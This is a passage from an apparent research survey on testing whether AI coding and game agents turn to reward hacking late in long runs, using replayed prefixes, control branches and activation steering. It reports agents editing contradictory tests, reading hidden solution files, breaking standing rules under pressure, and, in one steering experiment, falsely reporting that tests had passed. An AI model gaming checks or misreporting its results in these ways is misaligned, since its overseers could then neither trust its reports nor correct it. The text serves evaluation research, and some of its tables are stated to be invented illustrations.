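### Prefix Sampling: replaying the model's own attempts

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, also rebuild states by rerunning recorded steps, but use only steps written by the model being trained. In their method, Prefix Sampling, the model attempts each task eight times. If one or two attempts succeed, the model restarts from partway through a successful attempt. If six or seven succeed, it restarts from partway through a failed one. The method aims for a success rate near 50% because the model learns from the contrast between successes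 and failures.

The software rebuilds the state by feeding the saved responses through the same program that normally carries out the agent's actions. The tools run again and their new outputs go into the context, so the context and the files always agree. But if a tool returns something different, the next saved response may refer to an output that is no longer there. Zhu and colleagues saw no restoration failures, though they warn that each framework must still handle tools whose outputs vary. The number of prefixes MiRL lost suggests that an exact comparison of outputs might have found mismatches.

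The method adjusts how much of an old attempt to replay, which gives a rough idea of how hard it is for a model to recover from a bad start. The detailed results are for a 4B model on maths problems, where the prefix is the model's own partial reasoning. On problems the model normally solved seven times out of eight, the method had to replay about 80% of a failed attempt to bring the success rate down to roughly half. With less of the failed attempt in its context, the model recovered more often. The same might hold for reward hacking, in which case a short extract from a bad history would understate the effect of the whole history.

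The gains again appeared in complete runs, mostly as faster training. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, a 14B model reached the ordinary method's best score in half the time and peaked slightly higher, at 29.5% against 27.4%. A 32B model reached that method's best score about 1.5 times as fast but peaked no higher. Zhu and colleagues did not measure gaming.

### What the log leaves out

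Even after restoring the sandbox perfectly, the evaluator may not know exactly what was in the model's context, because agent software often changes it between steps. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, lists several common changes. Some software rewrites the system prompt (the standing instructions) on every request to update the time or the remaining token budget. Some adds a reminder after each tool result and deletes it before the next request. A log that keeps only the final conversation contains just one of the times and budgets the model saw, and none of the deleted reminders.

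Long runs also exceed the context window, and the software then drops or summarises the oldest turns. If Anthropic's servers do the summarising, the developer's record can still hold the full history even though the model received a shortened one. An evaluator who restores everything in that record gives the model details it no longer had at that point in the original run. The safest log therefore contains a copy of each request exactly as sent and a record of any shortening on the server.

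Some limits are tracked outside the context. The astropy agent may submit ten times, so after its eighth rejection it has two submissions left. If the evaluator's software restarts the count at the branch point, the agent gets ten more instead of two, and the pressure to cheat may drop.

The model's reasoning is the hardest part to recover. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the company's interface never returns its models' raw reasoning. Developers get either a summary written by another model or an empty field, along with an encrypted copy of the reasoning that they can send back. If they pasted the summary into the history as ordinary text, the history would contain text the model had never read or written.

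Anthropic also restricts what an evaluator can insert. Its interface reference describes a prefill as a request that ends with an assistant message, which the model then continues. Claude 4.6 and later models reject such requests. The evaluator can still write complete earlier turns for the model, as long as the conversation ends with a user message or a tool result. In the astropy example, the comment "this test is wrong, I will correct it" can appear in a finished turn, followed by the result of the edit, but not in a half-finished turn for the model to complete. The evaluator cannot write the hidden reasoning, because the encrypted copy also proves that Claude produced it.

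Editing the history can also cause real reasoning to be lost. On the newest Claude models, the interface checks that nothing before a piece of reasoning has changed. If the evaluator edits the agent's third attempt, for example, the request fails unless the evaluator agrees to drop the reasoning from every later turn. A support article, also called *Preserved thinking*, says this check applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and to accounts created since the end of August 2026 on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

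On Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, an outside evaluator can't use the reasoning in another company's transcripts unless the evaluator's account is linked to the one that produced it. If the accounts aren't linked, the interface drops the reasoning without an error, and the run continues. The interface also silently drops reasoning when a prefix bank moves to a model that can't read the old model's reasoning. For example, Opus 5.5 can't read any reasoning from the Fable or Mythos models.

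These restrictions don't apply to an open-weight model that the evaluator runs directly. The evaluator controls the whole input, including the reasoning, but has to reproduce the hidden formatting tags correctly.

### Control branches

The evaluator can test the rebuilt state by branching from the model's own unedited prefixes. The agent should game the task about as often in these continuations as it did in the original runs from the same point. Suppose 60 full runs reach an eighth rejection, and the agent games the task within the next twenty steps in 18 of them, or 30%. Ten new continuations from each of the 60 prefixes should also give a rate of about 30%. If the rate is 10%, the rebuilt state is probably missing something, such as a running process, the model's reasoning or the submission count.

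The check is fairly coarse, because each original run provides only one outcome. If the correlation between continuations of the same prefix is 0.3, the 95% margin on the difference is about ±10 points. The check also requires the evaluator to choose the branch point without looking at what came next. If the evaluator branches just before known hacks, the original rate is 100% by construction, and even a perfect reconstruction will produce a lower rate.

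The second control is a sham edit, an honest rewrite of the turn that receives the inserted hack, at the same length and in the same style. Comparing the sham with the unedited branch also shows the effect of editing alone.

On a Claude model that enforces the history check, both edited versions lose their later reasoning, while the unedited branch keeps it. The evaluator should therefore run the unedited branch both with and without that reasoning. The unedited version without it is the fair comparison for the edits, and the difference between the two unedited versions shows how much the missing reasoning matters.

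The third control, needed to measure drift within an episode, branches from an early state in the same runs, such as the first rejection, and continues for the same number of steps as the late branch. Anything odd about the restored sandbox, such as a broken network connection, should affect the early and late branches alike, so most of its effect cancels out in the comparison.

### Scoring the continuations

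Suppose the inserted hack concerns a second, easier test. Before its eighth submission, the agent replaced the expected text in that test, which now passes, while the contradictory test still fails. From this point, the evaluator can record five things:

- *New gaming*: the agent edits the contradictory test, or writes code that detects it.
- *Continuation of the old hack*: the agent leaves the easier test altered.
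- *Repair*: the agent restores the easier test.
- *Disclosure*: the agent tells the user about the altered test or the contradiction.
- *Refusal*: the agent declines to go on with the task.

The evaluator should record a separate yes or no for most of these, because they can occur together. An agent might restore the easier test, edit the contradictory one and admit to both. Only continuation and repair exclude each other, if the evaluator judges them by the file's final state.

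To detect gaming that occurs after the branch point, a scoring program should compare the final files with the files at that point. If it compares them with the original repository, it will find the earlier change to the test in every continuation that doesn't undo it, including those in which the agent did nothing wrong after the branch.

File comparisons can't detect disclosure or refusal, so evaluators usually need a model to judge the text, and the choice of judge can change the result. Tian and colleagues used two judges to measure how often agents retried a failed command without fixing the cause. After training on task success alone, the measured rate fell with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge but rose from 29.7% to 35.2% with Qwen3.8-27B.

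The length of the continuation also affects the results. If an agent has a 2% chance of starting to game the task at each step, the gaming rate is about 10% over five steps, 33% over twenty and 64% over fifty. Two tests with different lengths can't be compared directly, even if they use the same prefixes. Short continuations also miss repair and disclosure, which may come many steps after the hack. If an agent edits the test at step 4 and reports it in its final message, an evaluator who stops at step 5 will see the edit but not the disclosure. It helps to report gaming over a fixed number of steps and to let some continuations run to the end.

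### An illustrative result

The figures in the table are invented. They describe the astropy agent on a model that the evaluator runs directly, so no reasoning is lost. The original runs are the 60 that reached an eighth rejection, and each branched row has ten continuations from each of 60 prefixes. The figures are percentages over the next twenty steps.

| Starting point | New gaming | Old hack left in place | Old hack repaired | Disclosure | Refusal |
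|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eighth rejection, original runs | 30 | – | – | 20 | 5 |
| Eighth rejection, unedited branch | 28 | – | – | 21 | 5 |
| Eighth rejection, sham edit | 24 | – | – | 24 | 6 |
| Eighth rejection, inserted hack | 41 | 82 | 18 | 15 | 4 |
| First rejection, unedited branch | 3 | – | – | 4 | 1 |

The unedited branch is within 2 points of the original runs, inside the margin of ±10. New gaming rises from 3% after the first rejection to 28% after the eighth, a drift of 25 points. The sham edit lowers that rate to 24%, while the inserted hack raises it to 41%. The estimated effect of the hack is therefore 17 points against the sham edit, compared with 13 against the unedited branch. Comparing the final files with the original repository would have given a gaming rate of at least 82% after the inserted hack, although the agent added new gaming in only 41% of continuations.

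## What complete long runs show

A late-state test should reproduce what happens late in full runs, so an evaluator needs to know whether agents become more likely to game a task as a run goes on. Several studies record when agents cheat in runs that the agents themselves carried out from the first step. The cheating often comes late, but that alone doesn't show that the agents changed during the run.

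### When the first hack comes

In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), 17 models each attempted 38 tasks once. The instructions asked them to reach a pass mark and did not ask them to cheat, but they produced 105 hacks. For nine of the models, the researchers looked for the first step at which the agent showed a tendency to exploit the scoring. The median for this onset was 71% of the way through the run. Of the 51 onsets, 30 fell in the final third, compared with the 17 expected from an even spread. In Zheng and colleagues' annotated runs, the median first attempt also came late, at 60%.

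These percentages partly reflect when runs end. Once a hack works, the check passes and the agent has little reason to continue. Suppose an agent has a constant 2% chance of starting to cheat at each step and always finishes five steps after it starts cheating. The median onset is then around step 34 of a 39-step run, or 87% of the way through, even though the agent's propensity to cheat never changes.

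Some signs of hacking appear much earlier. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a classifier that scores whole runs for hacking. The researchers deleted one action at a time from hacked runs and measured how much the score changed. About 54% of the total change came from the first fifth of the run. A recurring pattern in the texts was that the agent inspected the test program before exploiting it. Zheng and colleagues also found that reconnaissance starts early.

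Reading a test program is often legitimate, so an agent can show early signs like this and still hack only late in the run. But if an evaluator makes a prefix from a late history by deleting the hack, and leaves in the agent's earlier search for a loophole, the remaining history isn't an ordinary honest one.

### A rising total and a rising rate

To see drift, an evaluator has to measure the share of still-honest runs in which the agent starts to cheat at the next step. Statisticians call this share the *hazard*. The cumulative total, which is the share of all runs with at least one hack so far, can't decrease even when the hazard is falling.

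The table shows 20 invented runs of several games each, with two runs hacking for the first time in every game.

| Game | First hacks | Total so far | Hazard | Total if the hazard stayed at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10% | 2/20 = 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 2 | 20% | 2/18 = 11% | 19% |
| 3 | 2 | 30% | 2/16 = 13% | 27% |
| 4 | 2 | 40% | 2/14 = 14% | 34% |
| 5 | 2 | 50% | 2/12 = 17% | 41% |
| 6 | 2 | 60% | 2/10 = 20% | 47% |

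The total rises in a straight line while the hazard doubles, because two more runs start hacking in each game while fewer honest runs remain. With a constant hazard, the total would rise almost as fast at first and then flatten. Twenty runs are too few to distinguish these two patterns. By game five, the hazard is estimated from 2 hacks among the 12 runs that were still honest, and its 95% interval extends from about 2% to 48%.

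Differences between runs also affect the hazard. Suppose half the runs have a 20% chance of a first hack in each game, the other half have a 2% chance, and neither chance ever changes. The hazard starts at 11% and falls to about 4.5% by the tenth game, because most of the hack-prone runs have already hacked and are no longer counted. Fixed differences between runs can inflate the rate after a first hack, as in the earlier two-group example, but they can't make the hazard rise from game to game. A rising hazard therefore means that something in the context or the task must have changed.

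Headline figures rarely show whether longer runs contain more hacking because the agent becomes more likely to hack or because it has more chances to. Roth and colleagues count a run as hacked if the agent hacks in any of its games. A model with a constant 10% chance of hacking per game would therefore have a hack rate of 10% in single-game runs, 27% in three-game runs and 65% in ten-game runs.

### Ten submissions to an impossible test

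Zhong and colleagues built ImpossibleBench from software bugs in SWE-bench Verified and 103 hard programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench, and had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests. A one-off change replaces one expected value so that the test contradicts the task description. A conflicting change repeats a check with a different expected result, as in the astropy task.

For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers kept an altered test only if both the original correct fix and an empty fix failed it. They also removed tasks whose original fix did not work in their environment, which left 349. The pass rate on the altered tasks serves as the cheating rate, so no judge has to decide what counts as cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. The measure misses agents that edit the test and still fail.

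Zhong and colleagues also compared agents that could submit repeatedly, receiving a report on the failed tests each time, with agents that could submit only once. Allowing repeated submissions raised the average cheating rate across models on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%. They suggest that models may be more inclined to cheat after honest attempts fail.

That may be right, but both figures are totals per task. Suppose the agents with ten submissions cheated on the first one as often as the agents with only one, which was 33% of the time. Then later submissions added 5 points of cheating, which is 7.5% of the 67% of runs that were still honest. If the agents used all nine remaining submissions, that averages a little under 1% per submission. On these assumptions, the hazard drops from 33% to below 1% after the first submission, whereas growing temptation would make it rise.

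The true drop is probably smaller. An agent that knows it has ten submissions can try honestly first and cheat later. The agents in the main SWE-bench set-up could also run the tests themselves before submitting, so some had already seen many failures by their first submission. The runs most prone to cheating would also tend to cheat first and leave the honest group, which lowers the hazard among the remaining runs even if every agent becomes more tempted with each rejection.

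Extra submissions also let an agent retry a hack that failed. On the ordinary SWE-bench tasks, where the tests were correct, repeated submissions raised the pass rate from 80% to 83%. Feedback might similarly help cheating succeed without making agents more willing to cheat. Counting how many runs first attempt to cheat at each submission, including failed attempts, would separate willingness from success, which comparing final totals can't do.

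Letting agents stop and ask for help affected cheating much more than the number of submissions did. In the main experiments, agents had to keep going after each rejection. When Zhong and colleagues let them stop by submitting a string that asked for human help, cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for OpenAI's o3. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less. The instruction that came with the option may have caused part of the drop, since it told the agents what to do about a faulty task. Either way, an evaluator who rebuilds a late state has to restore the agent's permitted ways of stopping as well as its files. If the original agent could ask for help and the restored one can't, the test could overstate GPT-5's cheating several times over.

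### Ten games of Wordle

Roth and colleagues built Hack-Verifiable TextArena by adding loopholes to a collection of text games. The agent gets a small simulated filesystem with commands for listing, reading and decrypting files. In some games a file holds the solution, and in others the agent can read the game's source code, which contains a planted bug. The Wordle bug, for instance, fills out any guess that is too short, using letters from the secret word. In two-player games, the agent may find its opponent's private instructions, or a file through which it can insert text into the opponent's context.

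The software that runs the filesystem processes every command, so it can flag hacks by a fixed rule, such as counting any read of the solution file as a hack. This makes the count reproducible, but it doesn't explain why the agent opened the file. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may do so out of curiosity. They regard repeated use of the same hack as better evidence of intent, and some of the models' written reasoning supports this view.

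In the ten-game Wordle experiment, the only hack available was to use the solution file. Two of the wider study's five models, Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5, never hacked in this setting, so the results come from 20 runs each of GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models often played several games before their first hack, and after it their hack rate was far above the overall rate.

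The delay before the first hack reflects a cumulative chance, which would also reach 50% after four or five games if the model had a constant 15% chance of hacking in each game. Roth and colleagues would need more than 20 runs per model to show that the hazard rises, for the reason the table illustrates. They interpret the delay as exploration, in which the model wins and loses some games before it comes across the file.

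Timing, as well as differences between runs, could make the hacking rate after an earlier hack higher than the overall rate. The rate after a hack excludes first games, but the overall rate includes them, and no model is yet familiar with the filesystem in its first game.

Knowledge of the loophole could explain even more. In a separate Wordle experiment, Roth and colleagues varied how hard the solution file was to find, with 30 runs per model at each of six levels. At the easiest level, the system prompt stated where the file was. At the next level, the file was in the same home directory, but the agent had to list the directory to find it. Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 read the file in every run at the easiest level and in no runs at the other five.

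The two models that never hacked in the ten-game experiment were willing to read the file once they knew where it was, though the prompt's mention of the file may also have looked like permission. A model that has opened the file in one game is in a similar position in the next, because it already knows where the file is. A rate close to 100% after the first hack would therefore be expected even if cheating itself had no effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning in one run is consistent with this explanation: "I've successfully leveraged the decrypted file from the previous game".

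Hacks that need a new idea each time might recur less often. Zheng and colleagues counted repeated attempts through the same loophole as one episode of hacking, and only 80 of their 314 hacked runs had a second, independent episode. The comparison is loose, since many of those runs would have ended after the first success, but it suggests that a test should measure reusing a known loophole separately from looking for another.

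Branching could hold the knowledge constant. The evaluator would take a run in which the agent opened the file in the first game and make a second version in which it only saw the file's name in a directory listing and then played honestly. Both agents would know where the file was, but only one would have cheated. Alternatively, the evaluator could move the file after the first game, so that the agent no longer knew where it was. If the agent searched for it, knowing the old location couldn't be the whole explanation.

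### Harder tasks and heavier threats

Roth and colleagues found that hacking rose steadily with difficulty in most combinations of model and game. They made Wordle harder by cutting the number of guesses from six to two, the Tower of Hanoi by increasing the number of disks from three to seven, and a sliding-tile puzzle by shuffling it more. Adding disks also lengthens the shortest solution from 7 moves to 127, which gives the agent more chances to look at the files. Harder Wordle games have fewer turns, so game length can't explain a rise in hacking there.

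Accumulated failure could produce a result like this, but a task's difficulty can affect the agent's behavior before anything has failed. In one reasoning trace from the two-guess version, the agent read the source code, noticed the padding bug, decided to exploit it and opened an answer file, all before its first guess. A model like this would game hard tasks more from the first step, with no change during the run. An evaluator who compares late states of hard tasks with early states of easy ones would mistake this difference for drift.

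Zhong and colleagues found the opposite in ImpossibleBench, where models cheated more on impossible tasks whose original versions were easier. The two findings are compatible because difficulty works differently in each setting. In the games, a harder setting makes honest success less likely but leaves the loophole just as easy to use. The impossible tasks can't be solved honestly at any difficulty, and a harder codebase also makes the cheat harder to work out. For late-state tests, the useful quantity is probably the gap between how hard it is to continue honestly and how hard it is to cheat, both of which can change during a run.

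Roth and colleagues found little effect from threats, but with 30 games per model at each threat level, they could have detected only a large one. If a model hacked in about 30% of games at each of two threat levels, the 95% margin on the difference would be roughly ±23 points. The Claude and Gemini models hacked less under heavier threats, perhaps because of the wording. Those prompts warned the agent that it would be "punished for losing or making mistakes", and some models may have counted breaking the rules as a mistake.

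Instructions about conduct had a clearer effect. All five models hacked less when the prompt told them to follow the rules, and even less when it explicitly forbade hacking, although hacking never disappeared. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% by telling it to stop and explain when it found a faulty test. A late-state test could check whether such instructions still reduce hacking after eight rejections.

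### Drift in other behaviour

Studies of behaviour other than gaming look more closely at change within a run. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a standing rule and twelve programming requests in a row, and checked after each request whether the new code obeyed the rule. In one condition, the rule for a payment system was to save time by trusting an earlier login check, while comments in the code called for checking again for security. In the reverse condition, the rule required the security check and the comments favoured speed. Other conditions set privacy against usefulness, and security against convenience.

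The design avoids several of the problems above. The researchers shuffled the requests in every run, so the late ones were no harder than the early ones. Every run continued to the end even if the agent had broken the rule, so hack-prone runs stayed in the count. Each request gave the agent one chance to break the rule and was scored as a rate per step.

GPT-5 mini drifted in the payment task with comments urging security. A judge model found deliberate violations in none of its ten runs at the start and in all ten by the ninth request. Neither differences between the runs nor a growing number of chances to break the rule can produce that pattern. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 mostly kept to the rule throughout the same task.

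Across all the experiments, Saebo and colleagues conclude that pressure from comments greatly increased violations, and that more steps also increased them, "though to a much less consistent degree". Without comments, violations were mostly rare. They rose over time for GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 when the rule required passwords in the code, but the judge found no sign that the agents had planned these violations. The agents may have lost track of the instruction. A long history without pressure may therefore produce little deliberate drift, so to find the cause of a late change, an evaluator has to vary the length of the history and the pressure in it separately.

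The violation rate after a first violation can easily mislead, as one result for Grok Code Fast 1 shows. In the payment task with comments urging security, the model broke the rule at every step in one of ten runs and never broke it in the other nine. Its violation rate was therefore 100% after an earlier violation and 10% overall, even though the rate did not change between early and late steps.

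It is uncertain how much of this carries over to gaming. Gaming a test would usually mean giving up a value such as honesty, whereas GPT-5 mini broke its rule to do something safer than the rule allowed. Most of the drift in the study went in that direction. The main exception was Grok Code Fast 1, which sometimes stopped anonymising user data in response to arguments in the comments that full records were more useful.

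*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) looks at how one unusual step leads to another. It uses data from Toolathlon, a benchmark on which 22 models attempted 108 office and software tasks three times each. For each task, Lee listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs had used, and treated a call to any other tool as off the path. Such a call may be clumsy or merely unconventional, and is not in itself reward hacking.

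After an off-path call, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off-path, from a base of 18.1%. The estimate uses 35,045 pairs of consecutive calls from cases where the same model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed at the same task. It includes trajectory fixed effects, which compare each run only with itself, so a run that is careless from beginning to end can't produce the effect, though it can in the Wordle comparison.

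Fixed effects don't remove differences between parts of a run. If one part of a task calls for several uses of an unusual tool, those calls will come one after another even if none makes the next more likely. Agents also retried a failed tool after about 47% of errors, and when that tool is off the path, the retry counts as a second deviation. An evaluator who counted single steps would likewise count one gaming attempt several times, because editing a test takes several commands. Counting each continuous attempt as one event, as Zheng and colleagues did, avoids this.

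Lee also compared successful and failed runs by how closely their tools matched the usual set, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap between the two groups was close to zero a tenth of the way through, 0.012 at halfway, 0.015 at three quarters and 0.039 at the end. Lee takes this as evidence of gradual drift that ends in failure, and the gap does first become statistically significant before the end, at three quarters. But it hardly grew between halfway and three quarters, and most of it opened in the last quarter, when an agent that was already failing might well have started to try other tools.

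Lee acknowledges that some unmeasured difference between runs could cause both the deviations and the failures, and proposes to test this by branching. The experiment would copy each run at the three-quarter point, let one copy continue unchanged, and either reset the other to a standard sequence of tools or prompt it to return to the usual tools. Based on a regression on the recorded runs, Lee predicts that restarting the third of runs that had strayed furthest would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. Lee leaves the experiment to later work.

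## Experiments with accumulated failure and pressure

In full runs, the first hack often follows many failures, but this doesn't show that the failures caused it. An evaluator can test whether they did by inserting failures into the agent's context, though a model may not respond to reported or invented failures as it does to its own. Similar cheating rates wouldn't show that it responds to both in the same way, because two prefixes can lead to the same rate for different reasons. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues therefore looked for a signal inside the model that tracks how badly a task is going, and measured it both after an inserted report of failures and during real runs.

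### A measure built without examples of hacking

For each token, a language model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Some concepts correspond to a *direction* in these numbers. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues call the direction for "this task is going badly" *task badness*.

They built the direction without any examples of cheating, so a high reading before a hack can't simply mean that the text resembles known hacks. Each model wrote short stories about 50 tasks, such as tuning a neglected piano or recovering data from a corrupted backup. In some stories the attempts work and the remaining job shrinks, while in others fixes break something else and old obstacles return. They told each model to avoid emotional words and never to state how the work was going, so that the direction would not simply pick up words such as "failure" or "despair".

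The researchers averaged the model's activations over each set of stories and subtracted the "going well" average from the "going badly" average. They also removed the main patterns of variation found in neutral dialogues. To measure task badness in a new text, they calculated how far the model's activations on that text point along the resulting direction, as a percentage of the residual stream's norm.

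### An inserted count and a real run

When the researchers varied the stated number of failed fixes from 1 to 20, task badness rose until around ten and then levelled off. Changing the length of the test run in seconds, which was also stated in the inserted text, had no comparable effect, so larger numbers alone don't explain the rise. If behaviour levels off in the same way, a prefix that reports twenty failures will have little more effect than one that reports ten.

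One experiment on real failures compared 48 cheating and 48 non-cheating runs of Qwen3.6-27B on an impossible coding task. In the cheating runs, task badness rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the norm over the ten turns before the first edit to the test file. It rose by only 0.2% in the non-cheating runs, which were aligned at the turn when hacks typically occurred. The two groups diverged about five turns before the hack.

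The reading fell soon after the agent tampered with the test. It peaked at 6.5% and was 0.8% over the last three turns, close to its level on a solvable version of the task. In runs where the agent kept failing honestly, the reading ended at 5.6%. A prefix taken well after a successful hack may therefore put Qwen in a very different state from a prefix with the same number of unresolved failures.

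The inserted sentence and the real failures both raise task badness, but the effect sizes aren't directly comparable because the researchers measured them differently. They pooled the three models' readings over the last 40 tokens of the text for the inserted sentence, but averaged over the agent's own turns for the Qwen runs.

### The rise marks the hack

No fixed level of task badness separated the runs that cheated from those that didn't, because 73% of the non-cheating runs at some point reached the level at which cheating runs hacked. The change within a run distinguished the two groups better. In 85% of cheating runs, task badness was higher in the three turns before the hack than it had been ten to twenty turns earlier. In a random pair of one cheating and one non-cheating run, the cheating run would have the larger rise about 77% of the time.

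Suppose, using invented figures, that one agent goes from 2% to 5% and then cheats, while another stays near 5% throughout and never cheats. A reading at the end would be the same for both. The 73% figure may be somewhat inflated, because a long run with a noisy signal has many chances to reach a given level. But the honest runs also ended at 5.6% on average, so a late snapshot of an honest run would look much like one from just before a hack.

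An inserted failure count may therefore reproduce the level of task badness without reproducing the build-up of failures. This is an inference, since Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues did not count cheats after the inserted sentence. With the weights fixed, the build-up can affect the agent only through what the failures left in the context and files, such as abandoned fixes, repeated error reports and the agent's own comments, none of which are in a sentence saying that ten fixes failed.

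However, the build-up may not matter in itself. Runs could start from different baselines, and the rise would then predict cheating better than the level because it subtracts the baseline. The signal might also rise because the agent has noticed the contradiction and begun to consider editing the test, which would make the rise partly an early sign of the hack.

### Pushing the signal up and down

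To find out whether task badness affects cheating, the researchers changed it directly, a technique called *steering*. While Qwen wrote its turns, they added the direction to its activations or subtracted it. On the astropy table-formatting task, cheating fell steadily as they subtracted more:

| Amount subtracted (share of the norm) | Episodes with cheating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 12.5% | 83% |
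| 25% | 39% |
| 37.5% | 10% |
| 50% | 0% |

On a second astropy task, adding 12.5% of the norm raised the cheating rate from its normal 41% to 75%, and adding 25% raised it to 87%.

With steering of up to 25% in either direction, Qwen still recognised that it could not satisfy the tests. Steering mainly changed how long it kept trying honest fixes. Among runs that cheated, the median turn of the first test edit was 45 without steering and 62 with 25% subtracted. The other runs with 25% subtracted kept submitting honest fixes until they reached the limit. Some of the fall to 39% may therefore come from runs that reached the limit before they would have cheated. A late-state test with a short window could likewise count a postponed hack as honest behaviour.

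Subtracting 50% brought the cheating rate to 0%, but the agent then often failed to register its failures. In 13 of 20 episodes, it repeatedly reported that the test had passed, even straight after output showing that it had failed. Among runs that didn't cheat, the agent pointed out the contradictory tests in 99% of its replies after a rejection with 25% subtracted, but in only 10% with 50% subtracted. An evaluator who counted only cheats would have seen a complete success. The agent still solved the ordinary version of the task in 20 of 20 episodes, but that check can't reveal the problem, because an agent that believes it has passed a solvable task is usually right.

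The steered agents still went through their own real failures, so the experiment doesn't show what task badness does without a build-up of failures. The pushes were also much larger than the natural changes, with a 25% push being about ten times the natural rise before a hack. The researchers conclude that natural variation in this direction probably accounts for only part of naturally occurring hacking.

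### Desperation

The method of building a direction from stories comes from earlier work on emotions. In *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic found that a direction for desperation causally increases reward hacking. A hack driven by desperation can leave no emotional trace in the text, so an evaluator can't tell whether a prefix makes the model desperate just by reading it.

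Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues built their own desperation direction and compared it with task badness. On the first astropy task, subtracting desperation at 25% of the norm lowered cheating from 97% to 64%, while subtracting the same amount of task badness lowered it to 39%. On the second task, adding that amount raised cheating to 83% for desperation and 87% for task badness. Subtracting a random direction left the rate on the first task unchanged, but subtracting nostalgia, which has no obvious link to coding, lowered it to 83%. Some of the effect of subtracting desperation may therefore not be specific to desperation.

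They also split the task badness direction into a mood component, which overlaps with 53 emotion directions, and a remainder that mostly concerns the state of the task. At the same strength, subtracting the mood component lowered cheating to 33%, while subtracting the remainder lowered it only to 70%. An evaluator who writes ten invented failures as a dry log may therefore convey that the task is going badly without producing the mood, which had the larger effect on cheating. But plain facts may be enough to produce it, since the direction has a mood component even though its source stories avoided emotional words.

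### Models and tasks that don't fit

The results are less clear for the other two models. GPT-OSS-20B worked on programming problems with a forbidden function that returns the answer. Task badness was higher in runs that used the function than in runs that solved the problem honestly, but it was just as high in honest failures. It also stayed high throughout instead of rising before the hack. Subtracting the task badness direction at 10% of the norm lowered hacking from 18.7% to 4.0%. One of two random directions lowered it further, to 0.7%, but also tripled the length of the model's output and led to many more honest solutions. Under the preregistered rule, the reduction was therefore not specific to task badness.

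Gemma-4-31B also showed a rise before hacks on an impossible coding task, although its cheating and non-cheating runs differed less than Qwen's. Steering could lower its cheating rate from 42% to 20% or raise it to 56%. In the business task with a competitor's finished work, cheating runs differed from the others only at the moment of the hack, and steering had no clear effect. The instructions for that task didn't explicitly forbid opening the competitor's file, and Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that task badness drives only cheating that the model knows is wrong.

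Some models cheat without a run of failures first. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) reports a post hoc analysis of three Claude 5.5 models on short impossible tasks. The length of the failing streak distinguished cheating from non-cheating runs no better than chance, and the median cheat came at the fourth turn. An evaluator would learn little about how such cheating begins from a test that starts after ten failures.

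### Telling the agent that it has failed

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) measured cheating by agents working under no added pressure, under repeated failure and criticism, or under a threat of shutdown. They wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the written specification. An episode counted as cheating if the agent edited the test file or submitted code that passed the contradictory test.

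Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 episodes. In the main study's other three models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro), repeated failure raised the cheating rate from 68% to 86%. The shutdown threat barely changed the 68% rate, leaving it at 67%, much as heavier threats had little effect in Roth and colleagues' games. So a reported history of failure can raise cheating even when the agent didn't make the failed attempts itself.

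The evidence is only moderately strong. Ozer and Nti's preregistered test pooled both kinds of pressure, and its result was not significant after correction for multiple testing. They separated the two kinds afterwards, in an exploratory analysis. The condition also combined failure with criticism, so the criticism may have contributed to the effect. When the researchers added a sentence giving the specification priority over the tests, cheating fell to zero for all seven models they tried, with or without the reported failures. The effect of failure in these tasks therefore seems to depend on instructions that leave the agent to decide which goal comes first.

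Their other study shows that the position of a pressure message can matter as much as its wording. Seven models answered a questionnaire with 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger sum later. Adding a sentence about pressure multiplied the models' discount rate for delayed money by 2.8 in a fresh conversation, and by 12.6 when the sentence followed their own calm answers to the same questions. Ozer and Nti think the models took the repeated question as a request for a different answer.

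The questionnaire is unrelated to gaming, but late-state tests could have the same problem. If an evaluator adds a message about a deadline after the agent's eighth rejection, the agent may take it as a hint that its honest approach is no longer wanted. A control branch with a neutral message in the same place, such as a note that the release page has moved, would show how much of the effect comes from the interruption alone.

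### Errors placed in a model's history

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) studies errors, not gaming, in a simpler task. The model gets a list that assigns a number to each of 100 common words. At each turn, it receives one word, adds the word's number to a running total and reports the new total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, varied the exact share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if it added the right amount to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an inserted error didn't automatically make later answers wrong.

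Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*. Every version of the history had the same number of turns, so length can't explain the difference. Length also reduced accuracy in smaller models, which did worse at turn 100 than at the start even after an entirely correct history. Models with more than 200 billion parameters largely avoided this decline, but inserted errors still made them less accurate.

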